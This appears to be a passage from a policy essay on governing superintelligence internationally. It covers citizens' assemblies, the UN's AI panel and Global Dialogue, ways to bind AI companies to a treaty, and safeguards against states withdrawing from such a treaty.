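In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think the United States and China would both hold back if each trusted the other to do so. That trust requires verification and a witness both countries find credible. An assembly chosen by lottery from the whole world could be harder for either government to dismiss than a panel of American experts. But its members would rely on specialists to interpret technical evidence,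 and those from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments.

### How far the UN admits other voices

The UN's two new AI bodies let non-state groups be heard but give them little power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They can assess evidence but not prescribe policy.

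The same resolution created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". More than 1,000 organisations took part in the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, alongside delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Outsiders could apply to co-chair discussions. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil-society network, gave a keynote in the part of the meeting meant for senior government figures (Chima 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

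Governments keep control of the conclusions. The next meeting's co-chairs will consider contributions from others, then hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings". Both co-chairs are ambassadors, one from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the other from South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants from civil society, universities and industry, at an event after the Geneva meeting, asked for more openness about how the agenda is set and for more than "symbolic participation". One campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants to make citizens' deliberation a regular part of the process.

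Even the governments had trouble agreeing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Of the recurring themes, access to AI technology was the most likely to produce commitments. The resolution also excludes military AI, so neither body can deal with the danger that one state will use superintelligence to dominate the others by force.

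### The companies that hold the capability

The companies closest to superintelligence would not normally be parties to a treaty about it, so their governments would have to bind them through national law. If the United States ratified a limit on training, for example, Congress might still have to make violations a crime, and a company could lobby against the law or challenge it in court. Voluntary promises, such as those in the Paris Call, are quicker to make, but companies can withdraw them.

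In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access to their systems as employees have. Landemore and Tang reply that these evaluators cannot reassure a rival government, because the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply.

Companies could take on international duties more directly. Intelsat's founders used two agreements in 1964, one for governments and one for the bodies that would run the system, and the private company Comsat signed the second. An AI company could sign a contract with the treaty organisation and accept arbitration. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, so if the company lost, the organisation might be able to seize its assets abroad. Such a contract would be most useful against a company with a lot of foreign business, and would do little if the company's own government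 protected it and it no longer needed foreign customers.

A seat on the treaty's governing body would give companies a reason to co-operate and bring in technical knowledge that governments lack. But companies would also have an interest in weakening the treaty's limits. The ILO handles this problem by seating employees as well as employers, and the two groups might well disagree about AI. According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to support an international slowdown.

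Leaving control with a company would represent even fewer people than leaving it with one government. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to follow either the chief executive or the company's governing structure. In the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it once AGI existed. Otherwise, the biggest shareholders would largely hold power. Landemore and John Tasioulas have proposed adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one, according to an article on Democracy Without Borders. That would widen representation without waiting for a treaty, but the company would have to agree to it.

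### Leaving a treaty on behalf of people who object

Under international law, a government can withdraw from a treaty even if most of its people object, though domestic law may be stricter. In 2017 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union, but that the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no veto. Scotland had voted 62% to 38% to stay, and it left with the rest of the United Kingdom.

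Voters can sometimes undo a withdrawal by electing a new government, as Americans did after the first exit from the Paris Agreement. They might not get that chance if a government left a treaty so that it could control superintelligence alone, because it could use the technology against its opponents at home. People who objected to leaving would then lose their protection from their own government. This is a strong reason to require wider consent for leaving a superintelligence treaty than for most others.

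The Vienna Convention lets a state challenge its own consent to join a treaty if that consent clearly violated a fundamental rule of its domestic law, but it has no equivalent rule for withdrawal. Drafters of a superintelligence treaty could add one by making a withdrawal notice valid only with proof of legislative approval. They could also require each member to write the treaty's limits into national law. A president who left the treaty would then still need the legislature to repeal those limits before companies could lawfully exceed them.

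Requiring more bodies to approve a decision can make joining a treaty harder, as well as leaving it. Suppose a president, a legislature and a citizens' assembly would each independently approve a proposal 60% of the time. If all three had to approve it, it would pass only 22% of the time. A treaty could require all three for withdrawal but only the president and legislature for joining, which would raise the chance of joining to 36%. A slow approval process could still leave a member exposed if an outside state were about to overtake it, so the treaty might need an emergency exception. A government determined to leave would try to use that exception.

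Wider representation does not always make a state more likely to stay. American trade unions had a seat at the ILO, and their leader, George Meany, was among its most persistent critics. After the United States gave notice, a cabinet-level committee reviewed the decision. In *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*, Carter (1977) hoped the unions and the Chamber of Commerce would continue to play active roles in the committee. The country left that November. If AI companies had seats under a superintelligence treaty, they might similarly press their government to leave once they thought they could win the race to build it.
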